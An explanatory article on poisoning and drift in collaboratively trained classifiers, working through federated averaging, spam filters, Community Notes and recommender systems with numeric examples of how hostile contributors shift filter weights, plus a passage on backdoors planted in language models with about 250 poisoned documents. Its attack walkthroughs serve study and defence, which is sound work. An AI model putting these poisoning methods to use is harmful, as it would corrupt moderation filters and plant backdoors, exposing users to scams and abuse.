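# Data Poisoning and Drift in Classifiers Trained by Many Contributors

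## How one classifier is trained by many contributors

A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, harmful or harmless for a post, and permitted or refused for a chatbot request. Its developers train it on labelled examples, which for many classifiers come from outsiders, such as users who press a "report spam" button or volunteers who moderate a forum. Any of these contributors can deliberately corrupt the training examples, which is called poisoning. Even when every contributor is honest, the classifier can make mistakes because the items it judges change over time, which is called drift.

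In this running example, which uses invented figures, ten independently run servers of a social network share one filter for harmful posts. The filter's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a very simple filter, each phrase has one parameter, its weight, and the filter adds the weights of the phrases in a post to get a score. If the score reaches a threshold, here 1.0, the filter flags the post. Modern filters use language models with millions of parameters, few of which correspond to a single phrase, but they also compute a score and compare it with a threshold.

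Say the users of the ten servers write 10,000 posts in a day, of which 750 are harmful. The filter flags 675 of the harmful posts and passes 75, so its miss rate is 75/750, or 10%. It also flags 185 of the 9,250 harmless posts, a false alarm rate of 2%. A higher threshold lowers false alarms and raises misses. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the threshold matters in real data. The study scored 219,577 posts from 50 servers on the Mastodon network with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, and counted 7.48% as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but only 2.71% at 0.8.

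### Labels, ratings and updates

The ten servers could pool their labels. Each would send a coordinator posts marked harmful or harmless, and the coordinator would use these contributions to produce the next version of the filter. User reports are also labels, though usually less careful ones. Akismet, a spam filter for website comments, learns this way at two levels. Corrections from all site owners train a global filter, and each owner's corrections also train a local filter for that owner's site. The company says that without the local filter, spammers would find it easier to "poison" the service.

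Ratings need more processing, since nobody takes a single rating as the truth. Collaborative filtering predicts how a person would rate an item from the ratings that other people have given, and the same calculation can separate the quality of the item from the habits of its raters. Community Notes does this on the platform X, where users write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$:

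$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is the rater's tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings, and their product is large when both are on the same side. The platform uses only $i_n$ to decide whether to show a note, and shows it if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

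In a simple example, let 1 stand for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", set $\mu$ to 0.5 and every $i_u$ to zero, and put half the raters at $f_u = 1$ and half at $f_u = -1$. If only the first camp rates a note helpful, then $i_n = 0$ and $f_n = 0.5$ reproduce the ratings exactly, and the note stays hidden. If both camps rate it helpful, fitting the ratings requires $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$, and the note is shown. The real algorithm also penalises large values. It penalises the intercepts $i_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as the viewpoint numbers (0.15 against 0.03), so agreement within one camp tends to be captured by the viewpoint term.

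The servers could let users rate posts for harmfulness and use $i_n$ to judge each post. But this method works only for items that enough people have rated. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the algorithm under the program's earlier name, restricts it to notes with at least five ratings and to raters who have given at least ten. To judge posts as soon as they appear, the coordinator would still have to train a text classifier on labels inferred from the ratings.

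Federated learning leaves posts and labels where they are. Each server trains its own copy of the filter and sends in only the resulting parameters or the change in them, called an update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training among organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, from training among devices such as phones, which may number up to ten billion. A bad update is easier to trace to an organisation, which has a name and can take part in every round, than to a phone, which usually takes part once and which the coordinator cannot address by an identifier.

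### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term federated learning and its standard method, federated averaging. A round begins when the coordinator sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the contributors (with phones, to a random fraction of them). Contributor $k$ then trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch, calculates for each parameter which direction would reduce the error on that batch, moves the parameter a short step that way, and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes through its data. The result is a local set of parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, which it returns. The coordinator averages what comes back, weighting each contributor by its number of examples:

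$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

Contributors can send updates instead of their new parameters. Because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, adding the weighted average of the updates to the old parameters gives the same result as averaging the new parameters with those weights.

Now take a single parameter of the ten-server filter, the weight of the phrase "double your coins", which a new investment scam uses. It stands at 0.8, so a post with no other suspicious phrase falls short of the threshold of 1.0 and passes. Nine servers hold 100 labelled posts each, including some of the scam posts, and their local training raises the weight to 1.2. The tenth server holds 300 labelled posts but has never met the scam, and its weight stays at 0.8. The new shared weight is

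$$\frac{900}{1200} \times 1.2 + \frac{300}{1200} \times 0.8 = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1$$

and the filter now flags the scam everywhere, including on the tenth server.

Averaging the parameters of large neural networks can fail. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate small samples and averaged each pair's parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the coordinator starts every round by sending out a common set of parameters.

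### Averaging without a coordinator

In a peer-to-peer scheme each participant does the coordinator's work for itself. It trains locally, fetches the parameters of a few neighbours and averages them with its own. Avent and colleagues point out that no single global model then exists, although the individual models can gradually converge on one. (They reserve the name federated learning for schemes with a central server; other researchers use it for both.)

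In FedMod, the system that Zia, Castro and colleagues built for Mastodon, each server compares its trending hashtags with those of the other servers and picks the most similar servers as peers (two in the main experiments). It then requests their parameters and averages them. By default, it repeats this cycle every 24 hours.

A server's result depends on which neighbours it averages with. If server 1 averages with servers 2 and 10 in the scam example, it gets (100 × 1.2 + 100 × 1.2 + 300 × 0.8)/500 = 0.96 and still passes the scam. Server 4 averages with servers 5 and 6, gets 1.2 and flags it. An auditor of a peer-to-peer scheme therefore has to test ten filters, each with its own miss rate.

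### Why the servers share at all

The most obvious reason to share training is a shortage of labels. Volunteers run most such servers and cannot annotate thousands of posts. In the FedMod experiments, local filters trained only on their own server's 128 labelled posts reached an average macro-F1 of 0.63 for harmful content. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items that should have been flagged and were; macro-F1 averages it over the classes, and 1 is perfect.) Sharing parameters raised the score to 0.71. Adding partners helped most where labels were scarcest. Going from two peers to ten improved the score by 19.60% when each server had 16 labelled posts and by 4.22% when it had 128. These scores do not measure agreement with real moderators, because Perspective supplied both the training labels and the test labels.

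A server's own posts also poorly represent the posts it receives from other servers. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2022) studied 30 servers of Pleroma, a network similar to Mastodon, and found that servers received more toxic posts from other servers than their own users wrote. A filter trained on one adult-themed server scored 0.95 on that server's posts and an average of 0.69 on posts from the others.

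Whether contributors share their data or only model updates depends on privacy. McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, where the text a user types includes passwords and private messages. Keeping this text on the phone means it doesn't have to be stored centrally, but the updates can still reveal private information. In a filter with one weight per phrase, an update from a single user can show exactly which phrases that user wrote. Inferring this from updates to a large neural network is harder but still possible.

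Sharing a classifier can also protect contributors sooner. The tenth server had protection against the coin scam before the scam reached it, and that head start is valuable against phishing, where fake websites harvest passwords. Mozilla.ai, in *Federate Phishing Detection*, cites a count of more than 10,000 new phishing addresses a day in 2025. Its detector, fed-phish-guard, processes a web address character by character, which lets it catch tricks such as "paypa1.com", and trains by federated averaging so that nobody has to hand over a browsing history. With ten contributors and three rounds it reached 95.2% accuracy, against 98.4% for a version trained on the pooled data. The 3.2-point gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy federation loses, because the pooled version made 20 passes through the data and each contributor made at most three. The test was also easy. *Federated Phishing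 URL Detection*, the project's software page, describes the contributors as simulated, and each received a random, balanced sample of addresses, whereas real users in different countries would meet different phishing campaigns.

### Poisoning and drift in the same filter

Poisoning targets a classifier's training, whereas in evasion an attacker leaves the classifier alone and rewords a post to get past it. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise groups attacks partly by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they occur.

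After its good round, the filter gives the scam phrase a weight of 1.1 and has a miss rate of 10%. In this example, 75 of the 675 harmful posts it catches each day are coin scams with no other suspicious phrase. In the next round, the nine honest servers again return a weight of 1.2. The tenth server's operator, paid by the scammers, labels their posts as harmless, and training on those false labels lowers that server's local weight to 0.2. The weighted average is now 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95, just under the threshold. All 75 scam posts pass, so daily misses rise from 75 to 150 and the miss rate doubles to 20%. The false alarm rate stays at 2%, so users have no additional wrongful removals to complain about.

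That attack was label poisoning, which limited the attacker to values that training on some set of labelled posts could produce. Update poisoning removes this limit. The tenth server can skip training and send −3.6, which makes the shared weight exactly zero. It can also lie about $n_k$, because the coordinator never sees the posts and so cannot count them. Claiming 2,700 examples instead of 300 would raise the server's share of the average from 25% to 75%. Robust rules are meant to address this weakness by replacing the plain average with formulas that limit the effect of a minority.

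Drift can produce the same miss rate without an attacker. Suppose the weight is back at 1.1 and all ten servers are honest. Over a year, a harmless nickname for some group becomes an insult, and 75 hateful posts a day now use it instead of words the filter knows. The nickname's weight is near zero, so the filter passes these posts and the miss rate is again 20%. In this example the right label for a word has changed, but drift can also change the mix of posts or how common harmful ones are. *HALTT* (2026), reviewing earlier tests, reports that hate speech classifiers consistently lose accuracy sharply on posts far in time from their training data. Earlier work had studied smaller or older kinds of model, so *Hatevolution* (2025) examines this problem, which it calls temporal bias, in 20 large language models.

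### How one error reaches every server

If each server had kept its own filter, the corrupt operator would have harmed only the tenth server's users. The other nine servers had labels good enough for a weight of 1.2 and would have kept catching the scam, but they replaced that correct weight with a wrong one when they accepted the average. Pooled labels can spread an error just as widely, but they leave the coordinator with posts that someone can reread and relabel. A coordinator that receives only parameters sees that one server sent 0.2. It cannot tell from the number alone whether the operator mislabelled scam posts or honestly labelled harmless posts containing the same phrase, such as posts about a video game in which players can double their coins.

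Averaging cancels part of the random labeling errors on different servers because those errors differ from server to server. When Zia, Castro and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the training labels on every server, the shared filters beat the local ones by 14.54%, slightly more than the 12.69% margin with clean labels. Consistent errors remain after averaging. When the researchers reversed every label on a quarter of the servers, so that harmful counted as harmless and vice versa, the score of the remaining servers fell by 8.21%, though it stayed 4.68% above that of their local filters. With half the servers reversed, the shared filters did worse than the local ones. The researchers describe such complete reversal as unrealistic among honest administrators but warn that malicious ones could do it.

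The damage can also outlast the round that caused it, because the next round starts from the corrupted parameters. Updates from honest servers will raise the weight again if those servers still have labelled examples of the scam. But if their moderators mostly label what the filter flags, they will get few new examples, because the filter has stopped flagging the scam.

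## Estimating how much an attacker could contribute

The corrupt operator in the ten-server example controlled a quarter of the average, which was enough to double the miss rate with false labels alone. Whether an attacker could gain that much influence over a real classifier depends on who can join, what each participant can send and how the coordinator weights it. The influence an attacker needs also depends on their aim, since getting one scam past a filter takes far less than ruining the filter.

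### What the attacker wants

Bursztein (2018), who was working on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't give the number of accounts involved or the effect on the filter, so this is good evidence that attackers keep trying, but little evidence of how well they succeed.

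A business rival or political opponent may prefer to cause false alarms, where the classifier blocks legitimate content. Bursztein calls this the weaponisation of feedback. He mentions a black-market post on how to use Google to take out a competitor and a group of 4chan users who in 2017 left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app.

A disputed case from the antivirus industry also concerns false alarms. Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files and verdicts through VirusTotal, a shared scanning service. Reuters' *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (2015) reported claims by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab. They said its engineers had injected bad code into common PC software and sent the doctored files anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rival products would learn to flag the clean originals too. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever doing this and called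 the accusations "meritless and simply false". It added that in 2012 an unknown party had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails it had obtained from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine.

Kaspersky acknowledges an experiment from 2010, in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal and afterwards published what it had done. In the Reuters account, which KrebsOnSecurity (2015) quotes, a German computer magazine instead created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared all ten dangerous. Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that it got a similar result by sending slightly modified clean files to a testing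 laboratory, but its chief executive doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

Whoever was right about the sabotage, the experiment showed that counting contributors can understate one contributor's influence. One false verdict turned into as many as 14 that looked independent. A coordinator who gave each company one vote would have credited the first company with only one, although it had in effect decided all of them.

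An attacker may also want a backdoor, for example a filter that passes any post containing a particular string of rare symbols. Ordinary posts don't contain the string, so the miss rate on them stays the same. Academic work on federated learning has often studied untargeted poisoning, a cruder attack that aims to lower accuracy in general. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) defend studying it in *Back to the Drawing Board*, on the grounds that a competitor could profit from a drop of a few points and the victim might never learn how accurate its model could have been.

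### What it can alter and what it knows

A user with one account can write posts and send false reports or ratings. A server operator also controls all of a server's labels, its update and its claimed number of examples. Anyone who can easily open accounts can also add contributors.

An attacker can poison the data on somebody's phone by getting false examples into the app. Poisoning the update is harder, because the attacker must break into the phone and take over the software that computes the update. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore expect an attacker to control fewer phones when poisoning updates than when poisoning data, but they expect each phone to do more harm.

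The same number of malicious contributors can do more damage if they know more about how the filter works. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, grade this knowledge from none to complete and note that an attacker can learn more as training goes on. A user who only presses the report button has to guess how the filter works from what it blocks. In federated learning, the tenth server's operator can see that "double your coins" has a weight of 1.1. The operator then needs only a rough idea of the other servers' contributions to work out how far to lower the tenth server's own.

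A coordinator normally prevents contributors from seeing one another's updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider it impractical for an attack to rely on seeing honest contributors' updates, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest contributor before computing its own update and might then miss the deadline. That reassurance does not extend to peer-to-peer schemes such as FedMod, where servers routinely fetch one another's parameters.

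### The dispute over realistic shares

Studies of untargeted poisoning commonly let the attacker control between a fifth and half of all contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that this makes no sense for a service with many users. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 0.1% of contributors for poisoned data and 0.01% for poisoned updates, based on surveys and discussions with specialists rather than counts of real attackers.

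The argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large network of hijacked devices, or build one. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and could instead use the same team to steal logins or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share, but would probably also control the coordinator's server, in which case no method of combining updates would help.

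At these low shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging kept most of its accuracy. With 0.1% of contributors training on false labels, accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. With 0.01% sending poisoned updates, it fell to 82.9%. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, poisoned updates lowered accuracy more, from 85.4% to 76.4%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that plain averaging is "highly robust". Robust rules did better, losing less than one point in most settings even when 1% of contributors were hostile.

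An attack that lowers accuracy by less than one point can still give a spammer what they want. In the running example, the corrupt operator doubled the miss rate, but accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 96.65%. Evidence that untargeted poisoning fails at a given share therefore does not show that the share is safe against an attacker who only wants to get messages containing one phrase past the filter.

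Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, dispute the premise about cost, because an attacker can invent contributors instead of hijacking phones, and free emulators let one computer pose as many phones. In their simulations with 1,000 genuine contributors, ten fake ones sent updates that pulled the model towards a useless one. Under plain averaging, this reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. With 100 fakes, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32% even under a robust rule that discards extreme values. They also dispute that plain averaging is safe against a few hijacked phones, because the model has no time to recover from a bad update near the end of training. If 0.01% of contributors are hostile and each round samples 100, the chance that at least one takes part in the last ten rounds is about 10%.

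Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps fake accounts out, so the two papers don't really conflict on this point. They say that a provider that cannot stop millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), whose last author also worked on the Shejwalkar paper, matches each assumption to a kind of service. Gboard and Apple's Siri have protections against fake contributors, while applications built on third-party software may not.

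They also compare prices, assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the target app. To take over 100 of 1,000 genuine contributors, an attacker has to buy 10,000 devices for $10,000. Adding 112 fake contributors gives the attacker the same 10% share for $112. The fakes did less harm because they had no real data to work from. Under a rule that takes the median of the updates, they reduced CIFAR10 accuracy to 49.04%, while hijacked contributors reduced it to 33.10%. A little real data closed most of the gap. At a 20% share, an attacker that hijacked one contributor and used its data to generate material for 249 fakes reduced accuracy to 13.29% for $250. Hijacking the full 20% reduced it to 10.61% and cost $20,000.

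The dollar amounts are only as reliable as the two assumptions behind them. Still, the comparison is worrying for moderation, because Mozaffari and colleagues note that an attacker can use suitable public data in place of a hijacked contributor's data, and the posts that a social network's filter classifies are often public.

More recent work has not settled on a realistic share of hostile contributors. Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues complain that researchers exaggerate the attacker's strength, yet they call 1% to 10% practical. Their simulations had 100 contributors, so 1% was the smallest share they could test. When contributors were selected at random and data was spread unevenly among them, backdoors became unreliable on tables of records, but several still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. These tests used plain averaging with no defence.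 One of their arguments that real attackers are weak also needs correcting. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001% when each round selects a tenth of the contributors, but that is the chance for one particular contributor. If ten of the 100 are hostile, the chance that each of five given consecutive rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

Larger shares remain standard elsewhere in the 2026 literature. *XFED* (2026) tests an attack with 1% to 30% of contributors hostile, and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) presents a defence designed for cases where fewer than half are hostile. Those figures look unrealistic for a phone keyboard, but not for a group of ten servers, where a single hostile operator is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss poisoned updates from organisations,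 arguing that contracts bind banks and hospitals and that professionals maintain their software. Small social network servers run by volunteers usually have neither such contracts nor professional maintenance.

For a backdoor, a percentage may be the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. These models were trained from scratch on pooled text, so the number does not transfer to a spam filter or to federated averaging. The result is still a reason to estimate how many examples an attacker could add, as well as their share of the training data.

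### From accounts to influence

When a coordinator samples contributors at random, a small hostile share does not appear in every round. Following *DROP* (2025), treat each of the $C$ places in a round as an independent draw that goes to a hostile contributor with probability $\rho$. The chance that a round includes at least one is then

$$1 - (1-\rho)^C$$

If 1% of accounts are hostile and each round samples 100 accounts, the chance that a round includes at least one hostile account is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If 0.1% are hostile, the chance is about 10%.

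| Hostile share of contributors | Rounds of 100 with at least one hostile contributor | Who treats the share as practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, as the ceiling for poisoned updates |
| 0.1% | 10% | Shejwalkar and colleagues, as the ceiling for poisoned data |
| 1% | 63% | Chen and colleagues, as the low end |
| 10% | over 99.9% | Chen and colleagues, as the high end |

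Sampling also makes the share of attackers vary from round to round, which matters for robust rules that work only while attackers are a minority. If 20% of contributors are attackers and a round samples ten, attackers make up at least half the sample in about 3% of rounds. With a sample of 100, this almost never happens.

An attacker's share of reports has to be calculated differently, because one account can send many. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reporting accounts (1%) are hostile and send 50 reports each, while the 990 honest accounts send one each. The attacker then supplies 500 of 1,490 reports, or about 34%. If the coordinator accepts only one report per account, the attacker's share falls to 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A cap of five would leave the attacker with 50 of 1,040 reports, or about 5%, but compared with a cap of one, it would discard fewer reports from honest users who report a lot.

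Bursztein recommends limits of this kind, either as a maximum number of examples per user or as a weight that declines as a user reports more. He also writes that attackers usually respond by buying more accounts and internet addresses, and that limits on what each can do have been a major driver of the black market in both. Under a cap of one report per account, the attacker in this example needs 500 accounts instead of ten to get back to 34%. The additional 490 would cost $490 at the $1 per device that Mozaffari and colleagues assume. A cap is therefore about as effective as the obstacles to opening an account, such as a waiting period or a phone number that the service has checked.

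Fake accounts that bring no new data are of limited help to an attacker. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) varied both the share of hostile contributors and the number of fake accounts each one ran. Increasing either strengthened the attack, but adding hostile contributors had a more immediate effect because they also supplied more data.

Caps also help in federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of each contributor's dataset can be a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. In the ten-server example, if the coordinator counts at most 100 posts per server, whatever number a server claims, the corrupt operator's share of the average falls from 25% to 10%. Its false labels still give it a local weight of 0.2 for "double your coins", but the shared weight is now 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.1, and the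 filter still catches the scam. But the cap does not restrict the value that the operator sends. If the operator skips training and sends −0.9, the shared weight drops to 0.99 and all 75 scam posts get through again.

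## Poisoning through labels and ratings

The tenth server's operator chose a parameter's value by sending −0.9. An attacker who can only submit messages, reports or ratings cannot do that, and must instead supply data from which ordinary training will learn the wrong thing. This takes little skill when the filter counts words.

### Poisoning a spam filter with real spam

SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The word's raw score is

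$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, and one that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few examples are weak evidence. To score a new message between 0 and 1, it combines the scores of at most 150 words in the message, those with scores furthest from 0.5. By default, the filter labels a message spam if it scores above 0.9, legitimate if it scores 0.15 or below, and "unsure" otherwise.

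Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked this filter in an organisation that regularly retrains it on all the email its staff receive. The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The organisation labels them as spam, and retraining raises the spam score of every word in them. Legitimate messages that use those words then look more like spam to the filter.

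Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "allotment" occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0. After 101 attack emails, it occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.91. The score of a common word that was originally in 500 legitimate and 50 spam messages rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore harms the filter mainly by raising the scores of less common words, and most emails contain some of these.

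In the experiments, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 messages (about 1%) made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. An attack using an English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings. The Usenet attack was much larger when measured in words than in messages. At 2% of messages, its emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so a limit on the length of training messages would have blocked this version.

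All the labels in this attack are correct. A moderator who reread the 101 emails would agree that they are spam, so reviewing the labels would not repair the filter. Someone has to find the emails and remove them from the training set.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one chosen message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the competitor's company, products and staff. The tests used 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails (6% of the inbox, although the paper says 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. This attack needs a larger share of the messages than the dictionary attack, but other mail keeps arriving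 normally, so the customer has little reason to investigate.

### Rejecting messages that worsen accuracy

The researchers' main defence, reject on negative impact, tests each message before the filter learns from it. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains the filter once with the new message and once without it, and compares the errors on the test messages. It repeats this five times and rejects the message if the average harm is large. Without the new message, the filter classified roughly 25 legitimate test messages correctly. Adding a dictionary email reduced that number by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Nelson and colleagues call these results preliminary.

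The defence could not distinguish the contractor's emails from ordinary spam. Those emails affect only the classification of a message that has yet to arrive, so accuracy on existing messages may not change. In the ten-server example, the same check would catch false labels on the coin scam only if the test posts included coin scams.

Their other defence resets the two thresholds after each retraining, because an attack that raises every score should leave the ranking of messages unchanged. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder. But with attack emails at only 1% of the inbox, almost all spam was labelled "unsure", so users had to sort it themselves.

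These percentages are a poor guide to modern filters, because SpamBayes treats each word as separate evidence and a filter built on a language model does not. The accuracy check has the same weakness with modern filters, because the weakness comes from the choice of test messages, not from how the filter processes them.

### Fake profiles

In collaborative filtering, an account's influence on one item depends on how the account has rated other items, so an attacker has to build a whole profile, meaning all the ratings one account gives. The attacker gives the target item the highest score to promote it or the lowest to bury it. The remaining ratings make the account look similar to real users, and the four classic attacks differ in how these ratings are chosen.

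| Attack | Ratings of other items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random scores for a random selection | Almost nothing |
| Average | Each selected item's average score | The averages of many items |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for very popular items, random scores for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top scores for items that a chosen group likes | The group's tastes |

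Suppose a social network asks users to rate linked websites for trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and hides a link from anyone who would probably rate it below 3. To predict Ana's rating of an investment site run by scammers, it finds the five users whose past ratings most resemble hers and averages their ratings of the site. They gave it 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the prediction is 2.0 and Ana doesn't see the link. The scammers then open three accounts, rate popular websites much as Ana did, and give their own site 5. The new accounts' past ratings resemble Ana's more closely than those of three of the five users, so the new accounts replace those three. The ratings are now 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5, so the prediction rises to 3.8 and Ana sees the link.

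Three accounts would be enough even if the network had a million users, because the method uses only five of them. The hostile share of all accounts is therefore a poor measure of the risk here. To reach many users, however, the fake accounts must resemble many users at once, which is why the bandwagon attack has them rate items that almost everyone has rated.

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) confirmed through theory and experiments that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation. Two other classes of algorithm, which they call linear and asymptotically linear, were relatively robust. Elsewhere, Van Roy and Yan describe a 2002 case in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that people who viewed a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide also saw a sex manual for gay men.

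### Poisoning matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation uses all the ratings at once. It places the known ratings in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and gives user $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and item $j$ a list $v_j$. The predicted rating is their product, $u_i \cdot v_j$. Training chooses the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{known}} (M_{ij} - u_i \cdot v_j)^2 + 2\lambda_U \sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + 2\lambda_V \sum_j \lVert v_j \rVert^2$$

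where $M_{ij}$ is the actual rating and the last two terms penalise large numbers. One common method holds the items' numbers fixed while it finds the best numbers for the users, then does the reverse, and repeats.

An account with an extreme position has more influence under this method. With one number per user ($u_i$) and per item ($v_j$), ratings $M_{ij}$ from −2 to 2, and penalties small enough to ignore, the best value for an item is $v_j = \sum_i u_i M_{ij} / \sum_i u_i^2$. If four honest users at $u = 1$ each rate a website 1, then $v_j = 1$ and the method predicts a rating of 1 for users at $u = 1$. A fake account at $u = 1$ that rates the website −2 lowers that prediction to 0.4. If the fake account's other ratings have put it at $u = 2$, the same rating lowers the prediction to (4 − 4)/(4 + 4) = 0, cancelling all four honest ratings.

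*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that searches for the most damaging fake profiles. The attacker starts with random fake ratings, fits the model, and calculates how a small change to each fake rating would affect the attacker's goal. The attacker then adjusts the ratings in the direction that best serves that goal, refits the model, and repeats. The goal can be to make predictions wrong in general, to raise or lower one item's predicted ratings, or to raise one item's predicted ratings while changing other predictions as little as possible.

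These profiles did the most damage but were easy to notice, because they rated items at random while real users mostly rate popular ones. Li and colleagues therefore added a second condition. If ordinary ratings of item $j$ have mean $\xi_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, the attacker draws a set of fake ratings $\tilde{M}$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i,j} \frac{(\tilde{M}_{ij} - \xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \beta R\right)$$

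where $R$ measures success and $\beta$ sets how much success counts against looking normal. On MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, the disguised profiles did slightly less harm. A statistical test that compared which films fake and real users rated flagged the undisguised profiles ($p < 0.05$) but not the disguised ones ($p$ around 0.7).

That is a weak test for a detector. The researchers also assumed, as a worst case, that the attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and the honest ratings. Later work extended the optimisation to other recommenders. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) applies it to nearest-neighbour methods, and *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) targets the short list of recommendations each user sees.

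### Looking for profiles that are too similar

The obvious defence is to find the fake profiles and give their ratings no weight. Early detectors calculated statistics for each profile, such as how far its ratings were from each item's average. Others look for groups of accounts that are unusually similar. If two accounts have each rated 20 websites and 18 of these are the same, they have rated 22 different websites between them, so their overlap is 18/22, or 0.82. Two strangers choosing among thousands of websites would rarely overlap that much, although members of one hobby forum might.

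Fake profiles copied from real users defeat detectors that look for artificial patterns. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tests fakes that duplicate a genuine user's profile within the same service and confirms that they are a known limit of detection. An earlier method, CopyAttack, copies profiles from a different domain. A coordinator could search its own records for near-duplicates, but would not find profiles copied from elsewhere.

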